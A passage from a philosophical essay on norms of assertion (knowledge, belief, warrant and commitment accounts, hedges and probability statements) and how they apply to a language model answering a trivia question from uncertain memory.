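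Defenders of the strong view also have to explain how much their evidence supports. *Assertion and the “How do you know?” challenge* argues that if this challenge supports the knowledge norm, it equally supports the KK thesis, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Many philosophers reject that thesis. The strong view is probably right about the default case, in which a flat statement suggests knowledge unless there are other clues. But the weak view does better when everyone understands that no one present knows the answer, as at the races or before an election. Mandelkern and Dorst can account for much of this, since they let the required credence vary with the situation and agree that a witness under oath should not simply say what she thinks. They attribute the oddness of "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" to a separate rule about how speakers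 must act while asserting.

### Sincere and wrong

Suppose that *To Serve and Protect* started on Station B. A model that believes it was Station A and says "It was A" breaks the truth norm and the knowledge norm but satisfies the belief norm. At its 55% accuracy, about 450 of a thousand such answers would be false, but none would be insincere if the model believed them all.

Some people think honesty for an AI should mean saying only what it believes, and Evans and colleagues used the word in this sense. If a system is wrong about which station it was, someone can correct the mistake. But if it believed A and said B, users and developers couldn't learn its belief from what it said, and correcting the belief might not change its answers. Following a norm of sincerity also doesn't depend on facts the model can't access, which is what attracts Yona and colleagues to faithful uncertainty. Faithful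 uncertainty is stricter, though, because the wording must show how confident the model is. Under the weak belief norm, "It was A" is equally proper at a credence of 0.7 or 0.99.

Others find the belief norm too lenient, because a sincere speaker may have no good reason for the belief. Few people in Kneer's survey approved when a man told a traveller her gate number on a hunch. This doesn't quite refute the norm, since a hunch may fall short of belief. Mandelkern and Dorst could add that travellers need a more reliable answer than racegoers do. But a man who stubbornly believed the same gate number for no reason would satisfy the norm, and it's hard to see why his answer would be any more acceptable to the traveller.

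The belief norm has another problem when applied to AI: developers could make a model comply by making it more confident without making it more accurate. Further training already tends to make models overconfident. If it led the model to name Station A in 99 of 100 runs when the right answer was B, the model's flat answer would reflect a very firm belief but still be false.

A speaker can also deceive while believing what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* gives the example of someone who reports that a blue Lincoln Continental was parked outside Mrs Jones's house last night. The speaker may believe this and say it to lead the listener to a false conclusion. A chatbot could mislead in the same way by choosing which of its beliefs to state. A norm of honesty that covered such cases would have to apply to what the speaker is trying to make the listener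 believe, as well as to each sentence.

### One credence, different answers

The model has a credence of 0.7 in Station A, so A is its best guess. On the weak reading, it believes that the series started there and may say "It was A". Mandelkern and Dorst recommend saying the strongest thing one believes, so this answer would even be better than "Probably A". The same would hold if the model adopted its record of 55% as its credence, because A would still be more likely than all the other stations together.

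A belief norm can also be strict if the standard for belief is high. Clarke argues, from the kinds of assertion that count as sincere, for a strong notion of belief that varies with context. On this view, believing something means ruling out every alternative that matters in the context. A model that names stations other than A in 30 of 100 runs has not ruled them out. If the question leaves all the stations open, the model therefore doesn't believe that the station was A and shouldn't say so without hedging. If the user explained that it must have been either A or Station Z, and the model never named Z, the unhedged answer might become acceptable.

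The two readings differ more sharply at lower credences. Suppose the model names A in only 30 of 100 runs and each of ten other stations in 7. On the weak reading it may still say "It was A", for the same reason that Jill may name Claire, even though by its own credence the answer is more likely false than true. A fixed credence threshold of 0.6 would permit the flat answer in the original example but not here, and the knowledge norm would not permit it in either case.

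Even on the weak reading, a speaker's credence doesn't determine what they may say. Mandelkern and Dorst think that two people can have the same credence about Miriam's ticket while one believes she will lose and the other suspends judgment. The first may say that she won't win, but it would be odd for the second to say so. It is unclear what that difference would be in a language model. A model that answers "Station A" in seventy of a hundred runs could believe it was A, or it could have no settled view and produce the most likely name when asked.

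## The view that speakers need good grounds, with or without belief

A norm that doesn't require belief is attractive if it is unclear whether a model believes its answers. Several philosophers think that speakers need only good grounds for what they assert. The cat owner broke no rule under this norm or the belief norm.

### Teaching evolution without believing it

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, proposed that you should assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and you assert it at least partly for that reason. As Borges and Medeiros (2016) explain in *Unreasonable Selflessness*, a claim is reasonable to believe if a belief based on the speaker's evidence would be justified, whether or not the speaker holds that belief. The evidence must also make the claim likely as a matter of fact. The second condition, "for that reason", rules out the forecast of a weather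 presenter who has good evidence of rain but predicts it only because an umbrella company is paying her.

Lackey supports this view mainly with cases she calls selfless assertions. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a devout Christian who believes in creationism. She admits that her belief rests on faith and that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming. She thinks teachers should present what the evidence best supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know it either. Lackey thinks her statement is entirely proper, and many philosophers agree. If they are right, both the belief norm and the knowledge norm are false.

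Another of Lackey's speakers is Sebastian, a paediatrician whose daughter was diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination. Grief has made him doubt his earlier belief that vaccines don't cause autism, although he knows where the doubt comes from and that all the evidence shows no link. When a baby's parents ask him about rumours that vaccines cause autism, he tells them there is no connection.

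Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Stella speaks for her school, much as a copywriter who writes "this toothpaste will freshen your breath" speaks for the manufacturer. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, answers with the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable, and who recognises that the illness produces this belief. Considering his loving family and stable job, he tells his wife that he has a happy future, speaking only for himself. Tebben still accepts the knowledge norm, because he thinks that knowing something requires commitment to its truth rather than belief. On his view Stella and Bruno know what they say, so their assertions satisfy the norm. Most philosophers, however, hold that knowledge requires belief.

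Borges and Medeiros think that Lackey's view leads to absurdity. If Stella may say that humans evolved and may also say that she doesn't believe it, she can presumably say both together: "Humans evolved, but I don't believe they did." By Lackey's definition, Stella would then be justified in believing that whole sentence. Borges and Medeiros argue that she could not be, because her evidence includes that evolution is false. This argument is unconvincing because Stella doesn't treat her faith as evidence. A simpler reason why she could not be justified is that believing the first half of the sentence would make the second half false.

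Lackey could deny that two proper assertions always make a proper combined one. An author may properly assert each claim in a long book, for example, but perhaps not that all of them are true. But she accepts that Stella's sentence satisfies her norm, and explains its oddness by a separate rule against misleading an audience. Borges and Medeiros reply that the sentence sounds close to nonsense, which is worse than misleading. That seems right in most settings, though a class that had just asked Stella about her faith might understand her well.

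### What readers think Sebastian believes

In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri tested whether people read these stories as Lackey does. In three experiments, he left out her statement that the speaker neither believes nor knows the claim. In a fourth, he stated that Sebastian "does not believe that there is no connection". Participants rated whether the speaker believed or knew the claim, and whether the speaker should make it.

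| Story and wording of the question | Participants | Speaker believes or knows it | Speaker should say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian, "at least on some level" | 99 | 89% | 84% |
| Sebastian, without that phrase | 51 | 73% | 67% |
| Stella, "at least on some level" | 150 | 81% (including "recognizes") | 87% |
| Sebastian, story denies the belief, "at least on some level" | 50 | 80% believes, 74% knows | 76% |

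Turri concludes that the cases support the knowledge norm, because people approve of the assertion but also think the speaker knows it is true. Tebben objects that Lackey stipulated that Stella lacks the belief and never claimed readers would naturally see her that way, so participants who ignore the stipulation are judging a different case. An experiment would count against Lackey only if participants accepted that Sebastian lacks the belief and then said he shouldn't speak. Ten of the 50 participants in the last experiment denied that he believed it, but Turri doesn't separately report what those ten thought he should say.

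In Turri's first experiment, people who more strongly credited Sebastian with belief or knowledge also more strongly approved of his answer, with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. So readers who find his answer proper may be assuming that he believes it. For Stella the correlation was only 0.26. Approval of her statement correlated more strongly with how bad participants thought it would be to keep evolution from schoolchildren, which 82% thought at least somewhat bad. The phrase "at least on some level" also makes it easy to agree that someone believes something.

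So the experiments weaken Lackey's appeal to common intuition, but they don't show that a speaker who really lacked the belief would do anything wrong by speaking. Whether a language model believes what it says is in doubt without anyone having to stipulate it.

### How good the grounds must be

Igor Douven's rule is to assert only what is rationally credible to you. Simion's *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility* sets out how Douven derives it. He starts from the premise that you should do only what it is rational to do, so you should assert only what it is rational to assert. He also accepts that believing something is asserting it to yourself. If it is rational to assert something, it is also rational to assert it to yourself, which is to believe it. So you should assert only what it is rational to believe.

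Simion objects that this doesn't settle when a belief is rational. Douven and Lackey have in mind the level of justification that turns a true belief into knowledge, leaving aside lucky cases such as June's stopped clock. But Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what one knows. Given that assumption, Douven's derivation leads to the knowledge norm instead. The objection seems fair, so the choice between the two norms has to rest on other evidence.

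Elliot's remark about the lottery is a problem for any norm of this kind. If evidence can ever make a belief reasonable without making it certain, odds of a million to one seem enough. Douven replies that even such odds don't make it rationally credible that a particular ticket lost, so Elliot should not have said it did. If Douven is right, a high probability is not always enough to justify an unqualified statement, which matters for machines whose grounds are mostly statistical.

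Jonathan Kvanvig also requires justification and not truth, but he requires the speaker to have a justified belief, so Stella's statement would be improper. In *Reply to Simion*, he defends a distinction between taking back an assertion and taking back only its content. The cat owner, on learning of the theft, would presumably take back the claim that the cat was at home without conceding that it had been wrong to make it. Simion doubts that there are two ways of taking something back. She explains the difference between such cases by saying that a speaker can do something wrong without deserving blame.

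Mikkel Gerken's norm requires a degree of warrant that is adequate to the conversational context. Warrant is a general term for whatever supports a belief without guaranteeing its truth. Depending on the context, the speaker can need less than knowledge or more. Gerken and Petersen illustrate the need for more with Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's records before operating. That example concerns action, but philosophers have constructed similar cases for assertion. In some contexts, including much scientific testimony, Gerken also requires speakers to be able to state their reasons.

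In Sanford Goldberg's version, the standard depends partly on what everyone in the conversation could reasonably assume about the listeners' needs and the quality of the available information. A user who has asked a chatbot to consult an archive could then expect better grounds than one who has asked it to answer from memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of such flexible norms still have to explain why people so often challenge assertions by asking about knowledge.

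### Whose grounds?

Lackey's norm seems like the natural one for a language model, since a developer could assess the support for an answer without first deciding whether the model believes it. But her definition still mentions belief, because it requires the speaker to have evidence that would justify believing the claim. It is hard to say what this requirement means for a model that can't believe anything. We could ask instead whether a person with the same evidence would be justified in believing the claim, but then we would need to know what evidence the model has.

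The model's training text may have included a television listing that named Station A. Training changed the model's numerical settings but didn't give it a file of listings to look up and cite. People are in a similar position with much of what they know, since few can say where they learned the capital of Peru. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has good grounds. Internalists typically look for evidence or reasons available to the speaker, whereas externalists may accept a belief that a reliable process produced. An externalist could therefore say that training gives a model grounds if it has made the model reliable on such questions. An internalist would want reasons that the model can give and didn't make up afterwards.

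Retrieved documents are easier to count as the system's own grounds because the model can quote them and the user can check them. But a model may name Station A from memory and only then attach an archive page that happens to agree. The model would then have a good ground, but it wouldn't meet Lackey's requirement that it answer because of that ground. A developer could test for this by replacing the page with one that names Station B and seeing whether the answer changes.

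The people who tested a model usually have the record of its past accuracy, but the model itself does not. On the externalist view this needn't matter, because the record is only our evidence that a process is reliable, and a process can be reliable even if nobody has measured it. For an internalist, the record could become the model's own ground if developers put the accuracy figure in its instructions. But the record would still support every answer in its class equally, including the wrong ones, just as the odds gave Elliot as much reason to write off the winning ticket as any other.

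Proper assertion may also not depend on the speaker's own grounds. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) argues that informative assertion requires speakers to help their audience form beliefs, and doesn't even require that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim. For a machine, we might then ask what grounds the user can inspect, whether or not they are the machine's own.

### Certificates for high-stakes claims

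In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for areas where an AI system's output can affect health, liberty, legal status or public debate. The system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give the reason. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has a proof of it. Jülich considers the rule closer to the warrant norms than to Williamson's knowledge norm, because the system need not know that the claim is true.

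A certificate normally has a technical part, such as a proven range for the model's score or a guarantee of calibration with its assumptions stated, and a public part, consisting of records that others can trace and dispute. In Jülich's worked example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a minister behaved corruptly over oil leases. The chatbot scores how well the public record supports the allegation, and an institution has set 0.7 as the threshold for asserting it. While the record contains only press reports and leaked documents, the system can establish only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81. An ordinary system might give a score of 0.73 and say that corruption is likely, but Jülich's must answer "Undetermined". Then a congressional committee publishes sworn testimony and internal correspondence, the range narrows to 0.76–0.84, and the system may return "Asserted".

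Even then, Jülich wants the chatbot to say that the allegation is now warranted as assertible on the available information, not "Yes, the minister was corrupt". This answer is more careful, but it is arguably a statement about the evidence rather than an assertion about the minister.

Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks a model whether it is poisonous. The model identifies it as a death cap from features that nobody has been able to describe. In tests, 9,900 of 10,000 such identifications were correct, but the model has no document about this mushroom to cite. Jülich allows a calibration guarantee to serve as the technical part of a certificate, but insists that a high probability alone doesn't entitle a system to assert anything. Without an acceptable public record, the model must answer "Undetermined". A user who took this to mean that there was no sign of danger might eat the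 mushroom.

The system could describe its evidence, since Jülich permits this alongside "Undetermined". If an institution decided that an audited test record is an acceptable public ground, the system could assert that the mushroom is poisonous. Jülich leaves such standards to institutions, so his proposal doesn't determine whether reliability is enough.

The demand for a certificate is more convincing in the minister's case. An accused person should be able to answer the evidence, and a system's 99% accuracy about other ministers gives him nothing to answer. The person with the mushroom mainly needs the warning to be right. If the model had called the mushroom edible with the same record, "Undetermined" would be a much better reply, because a meal isn't worth a 1% chance of fatal poisoning. How much support a speaker needs for a claim seems to depend on how bad an error would be, as Gerken's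 norm allows, and not only on whether others can inspect the grounds.

Jülich accepts that frequent abstention could drive frustrated users to less careful systems. It could also be unfair, because groups poorly represented in the data may receive "Undetermined" more often.

### Station A on a 55% record

Suppose a model names Station A from memory and has been right on 55% of such questions. It lacks the level of justification that Lackey and Douven require, so it shouldn't say "It was A", even if the series did start there. Its 70 matching runs don't help, because the 55% already reflects them. "There is a 55% chance it was A" has better support, provided the model has access to that record.

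Jülich's rule wouldn't normally apply to television trivia, but it might if a lawsuit over broadcasting rights depended on the answer. Suppose the system based its score on a record of 1,000 marked answers, giving a range of roughly 0.52 to 0.58. The whole range is below 0.7, so under the rule in the worked example the status is "Denied", not "Undetermined". Jülich's statuses concern whether the support reaches the threshold, so "Denied" needn't mean that the station wasn't A. But a user would surely read it that way, and would be wrong more often than right.

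If the model instead searches an archive and finds the original schedule, any of these views that doesn't require belief allows it to say "It was A". This holds even if its memory favours Station B, so long as it answers A because of the schedule. It would then be much like Stella in front of her class.

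## The view that asserting is taking responsibility, and what hedges take back

If Lackey is right, Stella may teach her class that humans evolved even though she doesn't believe it. Belief matters even less on commitment accounts, which hold that to assert a claim is to take on duties to defend it if challenged and to withdraw it if the defence fails. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, discusses these duties as what John MacFarlane calls "downstream" norms, because they follow from speaking. Rules about when one may speak, including the knowledge, truth, belief and justification norms, are "upstream" norms. A commitment account describes what speakers must do once they have asserted p, whatever they believed at the time, rather than filling in C in "assert p only if C".

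If asserting is taking responsibility, we can judge whether a language model has asserted that the series started on Station A without settling the hard question of whether it believes this. But someone must be able to owe the user a defence of the claim, and whether anyone can is also a hard question.

### From affidavits to challenges

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce compared asserting to swearing an affidavit. Someone who swears before a magistrate that a statement is true faces penalties if it is false. Peirce thought everyday assertion works the same way, except that the usual penalty is losing some of one's reputation for truthfulness.

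Shapiro doubts that accepting a penalty is enough. Suppose a detective declares that he'll eat his hat if Smith turns out to be innocent. If someone produces an apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the detective had better answer it. But if someone merely asks for his evidence of Smith's guilt, he can reply "Just wait and you'll see" without breaking any obligation. A detective who flatly asserts that Smith is guilty can't dismiss the request so easily.

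Robert Brandom's account, which Shapiro prefers, treats answering challenges as part of asserting. Asserters must respond to an appropriate challenge by supporting the claim, disarming the challenge or taking the claim back. They also license others to repeat the claim and pass challenges back to its source. If a woman at the bus stop tells you that the last bus has gone, you can tell the next person who arrives, and if he asks how you know, you can refer him to her.

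Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, separates two duties that other writers had treated as one. Accountability is being open to criticism if the claim is false. Discursive responsibility is the duty to show that the claim is true when someone asks "How do you know?" or "Is that true?" A speaker can have either without the other. At a dinner, a man says he bets that two absent colleagues, Maria and Luigi, are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can fairly reply that he was only guessing. But if he never invited Maria and had begged Luigi to stay late at the office, the others can blame him for what he suggested once they find out. Someone who defends an absurd thesis purely for debate has to produce arguments, but nobody may blame him if the thesis is false.

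Marsili thinks that assertion brings both duties and also requires the speaker to present the claim as true. On this account, the cat owner was accountable for saying that the cat was at home, but had a good excuse.

### What "I think" weakens

Other philosophers think asserting is more like writing a cheque, a comparison Max Black made in 1952. People who write a cheque represent themselves as having the money in the bank, and people who say "Oysters are edible" represent themselves as knowing it, or at least as not disbelieving it. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue in *Hedged Assertion* that theories of this kind explain hedges better than commitment accounts do.

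They sort hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think", "I suspect" or "if I'm not mistaken", attribute a weak attitude to the speaker. Evidential hedges, such as "reportedly", "apparently" or "perhaps", indicate a kind of evidence that people usually consider unreliable. Not every qualification is a hedge. "Frankly, Jane left the party" is blunter than "Jane left the party" but no weaker.

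If a hedge weakens a commitment, an unhedged assertion must carry that commitment at full strength. Benton and van Elswyk think it is the commitment of someone who represents themselves as knowing what they say. Part of their evidence is where English speakers can put verbs like "think" and "know". "Jane left the party, I think" is natural, but "Jane left the party, I know" sounds redundant, as if "Jane left the party" had already conveyed that the speaker knows. It sounds fine in reply to someone who has just said that Jane left, but then the speaker is conceding a point, not informing anyone.

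Their main hypothesis is that a speaker's responsibility varies with the position they represent themselves as being in. Someone who says "Jane left the party" is responsible for knowing that she did, but if they add "I think", they only need grounds for thinking so, which are easier to have.

Benton and van Elswyk doubt that commitment accounts can explain this. On those accounts, asserting a claim essentially involves taking on a duty to defend it. An assertion also suggests that the speaker believes the claim, but only as a side effect, because people don't normally agree to defend what they doubt. A hedge changes that suggestion, which should leave the duty as it was, but the hedge changes the duty too.

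This argument seems too quick, because speakers can also change a duty directly. A shopkeeper who marks a lamp "sold as seen" offers a smaller guarantee, whatever he knows about the lamp. A speaker who says "I guess" could likewise be telling listeners which challenges he is prepared to answer, as the man at the dinner was. But commitment accounts still have to explain why people reduce their duties by using words about attitudes and evidence rather than duties. The cheque theory can explain this because it holds that the attitude or the evidence is what the speaker is responsible for.

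### Is a hedged assertion an assertion?

If hedged claims are assertions, many of them violate the knowledge norm, since people often hedge because they don't know. The norm's defenders therefore need to treat "Jane left the party, I think" as a different speech act, closer to a conjecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires. Benton and van Elswyk admit that this approach may need as many speech acts as there are epistemic positions.

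Rachel McKinnon counts guesses, guarantees and everything between them as assertions, and requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons suited to the context. Her norm easily covers hedged claims, but makes it hard to see what a speaker retreats from by hedging. If hedged claims are assertions, someone who hedges because she falls short of the standard for her context breaks Sanford Goldberg's norm, even though she is open about falling short. Goldberg has suggested that such remarks are assertions only by courtesy. Benton and van Elswyk reply that a speaker who announces that she is breaking a rule still breaks it.

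Whether hedged claims count as assertions would matter a good deal if a rule for AI systems covered only assertions. If they don't count, a developer could satisfy even the strictest truth norm by training a model to put "I think" before everything. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk proposes a norm that avoids this problem by covering both hedged and flat statements. Under this norm, speakers should use a declarative sentence only if they occupy the epistemic position it signals. A flat statement then requires knowledge, "I think" requires thinking it, and "probably" requires that the claim be probable for the speaker.

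### What an AI hedge takes back, and for whom

Suppose the model answers the television question with "Probably A". On van Elswyk's account, "probably" cancels the usual signal that the speaker knows. A listener can no longer reasonably ask "How do you know?" but can still ask "Why is that probable?", so the hedge removes only part of the duty to defend the claim.

When the model hedges, the user also loses some of her right to pass challenges on to it. Suppose the model says "Probably A", and she writes "It was A" in an exhibition catalogue. If her editor asks how she knows, she may refer the editor to the model for the claim that it was probably A, but she must answer for the stronger claim herself. If the model had said flatly that it was A, she could have referred the editor to it for that claim too.

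In return, the listener gets a warning. Van Elswyk thinks hedges exist to give this warning. If they only protected speakers, listeners would gain nothing from them and have little reason to heed them. Without hedges, a speaker who doesn't know would have to choose between saying nothing and pretending to know. A model that names Station A in 70 of 100 runs faces this choice if it can only make flat statements or abstain.

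Whether a phrase is a hedge depends on the question it answers. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk gives the example "I think that the monstera wilted." This is a hedged answer to someone who asks which plant wilted, but an unhedged answer to someone who asks whether you think that the monstera wilted, because that question is about your opinion. So if a user asks a model "Do you think it was Station A?" and the model answers "I think it was Station A," it has made an unhedged claim about what it thinks. That claim is arguably harder to defend than a claim about which station it was, since it is disputed whether the model thinks anything.

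Speakers can also hedge by reporting someone else's position. "Theresa said that the monstera wilted" answers the question about the plant without conveying that the speaker knows whether it wilted. A model that can search can hedge in the same way by saying "The archive page lists Station A." This sentence attributes no attitude to the model, and it gives the user a source to check.

### "AI can make mistakes"

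Chatbots often come with a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". This notice fails the ordinary test for a hedge on each answer, which is whether it makes "How do you know?" an odd question to ask. The question is odd after "Probably A" but natural after a flat "It was A" with the notice underneath, because people can admit that they sometimes make mistakes and still claim to know that it was A.

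Van Elswyk similarly argues that a speaker who says "Don't hold me to this, but …" is trying to avoid blame, but hasn't indicated a weaker position towards the claim that follows. The phrase isn't a hedge, because listeners learn nothing from it about how good the speaker's grounds are. The standing notice does convey something about reliability, but only about the system in general. The same notice appears under an answer that the model gives in every run and under one that it gives in 30 runs of 100.

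The notice might still release the speaker from the duty to defend its answers. Rudy Hiller imagines an employee who tells a colleague that the firm will cut jobs within a few weeks, but says that she won't discuss it further. He argues that she can't have taken on a duty to answer challenges when she has just refused to answer them. Similarly, a man who promises to do something but adds that it depends on how he feels at the time hasn't promised anything.

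Shapiro thinks promising and asserting differ. Plausibly, nobody can promise to do something without presenting themselves as intending to do it, but people can assert something without presenting themselves as accepting a duty. They acquire the duty by asserting, and they still have it if they disown it. Brandom allows "bare assertions", in which the speaker disowns the duty, as exceptions. He doesn't think speakers could disown it in general, because part of the point of an assertion is that other people can rely on it when challenged. A notice that disowned every answer a system gives would come close to what Brandom rules out.

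If Shapiro is right, a disclaimer can leave users worse off without reducing anyone else's responsibility. He accepts that a remark such as "I wouldn't put any stock in this claim if I were you" may remove a listener's right to defend the claim by citing the speaker, while the speaker remains committed to it. A notice telling users to check everything could have the same effect. The user with the exhibition catalogue could no longer refer her editor to the chatbot, but whoever was answerable for the flat "It was A" would be no less answerable for it.

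### Hedging everything

A developer might prefer to express the doubt in each answer by having the model begin with "Probably" or "I think". These are real hedges, and van Elswyk's norm permits them even when the model knows the answer, since anyone who knows something also thinks it. The norm prohibits speakers only from signaling a stronger position than they have.

Such a model seems to have reduced its responsibility for each answer. If the series started on Station B, "Probably A" may still have been defensible. But the model remains responsible for A having been probable on its evidence.

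A model that hedges every answer no longer shows users which answers are less reliable. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is right 95% of the time on 500 of them and 55% of the time on the other 500. It makes 25 errors in the first group and 225 in the second. If it hedges only the second group, a user with time to check 500 answers can check those and find 225 of the 250 errors. If it puts "probably" before all 1,000, every hedge is accurate, since each answer is more likely right than wrong, but the user has to choose 500 answers at random and will find only about 125 errors.

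Van Elswyk describes people who hedge for their own convenience in similar terms. They hedge to avoid blame, protect their reputation or keep the peace, and their listeners lose the stronger belief they could have had. They are also very hard to catch, because they can always claim to have been unsure. Van Elswyk adds that they mislead their listeners, since a speaker who says "I think" normally implies that they don't know. Developers are easier to catch, because they can measure how often the model is right when it hedges and when it doesn't, and the results would immediately show if it hedged its most reliable answers.

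Regular listeners may also learn to discount hedges. If a friend says "probably" even about things she knows, people who know her habits can be more confident in what she says than her wording suggests. Users could likewise learn to read a model's constant "Probably A" as "It was A". The hedge would then no longer warn them, and it would be hard to argue that it still excused the model. So blanket hedging reduces responsibility only while listeners take it at face value, but it then also deprives them of information. Selective hedging may even be better for a speaker's reputation. Van Elswyk cites a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, in which participants found speakers who had been wrong more believable if those speakers had expressed hesitation.

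### Who owes the defence

Peirce's penalties and Brandom's duties both need somebody to bear them. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine did. Andreas Matthias described several in 2004. In one, a lift that learns from traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift would do.

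Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a more personal responsibility gap. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you, not to the public, to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. It is unclear who owes this when the speaker is a chatbot. Philip Nickel holds that the responsibility lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. Green and Michel assign it to the engineers. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that two earlier systems, LaMDA and Sparrow, could assert anything themselves if asserting requires being open to sanctions, because losing credibility isn't bad for a system without interests.

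Löhr thinks the company is responsible only some of the time. He imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, whose manual warns that it is still learning and won't get everything right immediately. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn the oven on at six, Löhr thinks it would be futile to complain to Amazon, because the device isn't defective and nobody at the company could have foreseen or controlled the mistake. He concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do.

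This argument depends heavily on the manual, which resembles a standing disclaimer. A warning that errors will happen looks more like an excuse than a release from responsibility, and as Marsili points out, only someone who was already responsible needs an excuse. This excuse is also unavailable for a model whose settings the developer fixed before launching it.

A developer may be unable to foresee that the model will name Station A. But it can find out that the model's answers to such questions are wrong 45% of the time and train the model to hedge them. So even if Löhr is right about individual mistakes, the developer can reasonably be expected to take responsibility for how confident its model sounds.

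Part of Löhr's gap remains. A user who wrote to the company to ask how it knew that the series started on Station A would get no useful answer, because no one there made that claim. The model can reply to the question, but it has nothing to lose if its reasons are bad. Marsili's comparison with anonymous speakers doesn't quite close the gap. He holds that people who post falsehoods anonymously are still accountable, since others could rightly blame them if they learned who they were, but there may be no such person behind the chatbot's answer. The two duties he distinguishes could still fall to different parties, with the model answering challenges and the company taking the criticism when an answer is false.

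### Defending Station A

A commitment account allows the model to say "It was A" with a credence of 0.7 and a record of 55%, but a problem arises if a user challenges the claim. Suppose she replies that she clearly remembers watching the first episode on Station B. On Brandom's account, the model must now support its claim, show that hers is groundless, or withdraw. The model is answering from memory and has no schedule to cite, and the fact that it would say "A" in 70 of 100 runs is hardly a defence, so it should withdraw.

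If a chatbot withdraws its answer every time a user objects, though, it will also withdraw correct ones. Shapiro notes that people who assert things lightly and retract them whenever challenged may lose the standing that lets others rely on their word. A chatbot's withdrawal also reaches very few of the people who need it. If a thousand users ask the question, the model will tell about 700 of them that it was Station A, and only the one who objects will get a retraction.

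The weaker replies are easier to defend. A record of 55% is just about enough to defend "Probably A", if the model can cite it. If the model says "My guess is A", it may decline to say how it knows, but like the man at the dinner, it would still deserve criticism if it had clear evidence for Station B. If it says "I don't know", it has no station to defend. It can also defend "I am 70% confident" by its consistency and "There is a 55% chance" by its record, but only if these replies are claims about its consistency and its record, not hedged claims about the station.

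## What a probability statement says

"There is a 55% chance it was Station A" could be a claim about a record or a hedged claim about a station, depending on what probability statements mean. The speaker might be describing something other than the station, such as their own confidence or the available evidence. They might be expressing their confidence without describing it. Or the 55% might be part of what they believe, and perhaps even know.

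### Describing, voicing and believing

Descriptivists think that people use probability statements to describe the world, as they do with other statements. A speaker could be describing objective chance, which doesn't depend on anyone's information, but this reading doesn't work well for a past broadcast. Swanson's *Probability in Philosophy of Language* describes a deterministic raffle in which Bob bought four of the hundred tickets. Someone who hasn't heard the result can properly say that there is a 4% chance that Bob won, although the objective chance was always 0 or 1. Likewise, the series either started on Station A or didn't, so if "likely" meant objective chance, both "70% likely" and "55% likely" would be false.

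A speaker might instead be describing their own credence, so that "It is 70% likely that it was A" means "My credence that it was A is 0.7". Or they might be describing evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, use an example to distinguish evidential probability from credence and objective chance. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin for a second toss. After the first toss, the objective chance of heads on the second is 0 or 1. If you know the setup but not which coin was chosen, the evidential probability of heads is ½, and your own credence could be anything.

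Expressivists deny that the speaker is describing any of these things. If Cleopatra says "Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's", she expresses a belief, but she is talking about ships, not her beliefs. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, takes this example from Allan Gibbard and extends it to probability. If Cleopatra says the fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses a high credence without saying that she has one. Swanson suggests that the speaker in the raffle case communicates something like an estimate of whether Bob won, and that arguably no fact about the world makes the estimate true or false.

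Moss (2018) also denies that probability statements describe the speaker, but she puts the probability into the content of the belief. On the traditional view, the content of a belief divides the ways the world might be into those that fit the belief and those that don't. For Moss, it divides the possible assignments of probability instead. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* sets out the idea in symbols. If µ is an assignment of probabilities, the content of "It is 70% likely that it was A" is the set {µ : µ(A) = 0.7}. This set contains every assignment that gives Station A a probability of 0.7, whatever probabilities it gives to anything else.

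To believe this content, one only needs a credence of 0.7 that it was A. MacFarlane (2019) notes in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* that someone can believe that snow is likely without any belief about objective chances, past frequencies, evidence or anyone's state of mind. Moss makes the more radical claim that a credence of this kind can be knowledge.

### When the user says 20%

Suppose the user remembers watching the first episode on Station B and replies, "No, it's only 20% likely that it was A." If she and the model are each describing their own credence, 0.2 and 0.7, both can be right. But she seems to be contradicting the model. The same problem arises if each is describing what their own evidence supports.

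A descriptivist could say that both are talking about all the evidence that anyone could obtain. They would then really disagree, but neither would know enough to make their claim. The philosopher Huw Price made this point in 1983 with a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has probably succeeded, and that tests could settle the matter but are too painful and expensive to be worth doing. The surgeon can't be reporting what the test results would support, because nobody has them. If the original schedule survives in an archive, the obtainable evidence probably makes Station A either almost certain or almost impossible. A model that said "70% likely" would then be wrong whichever station it was.

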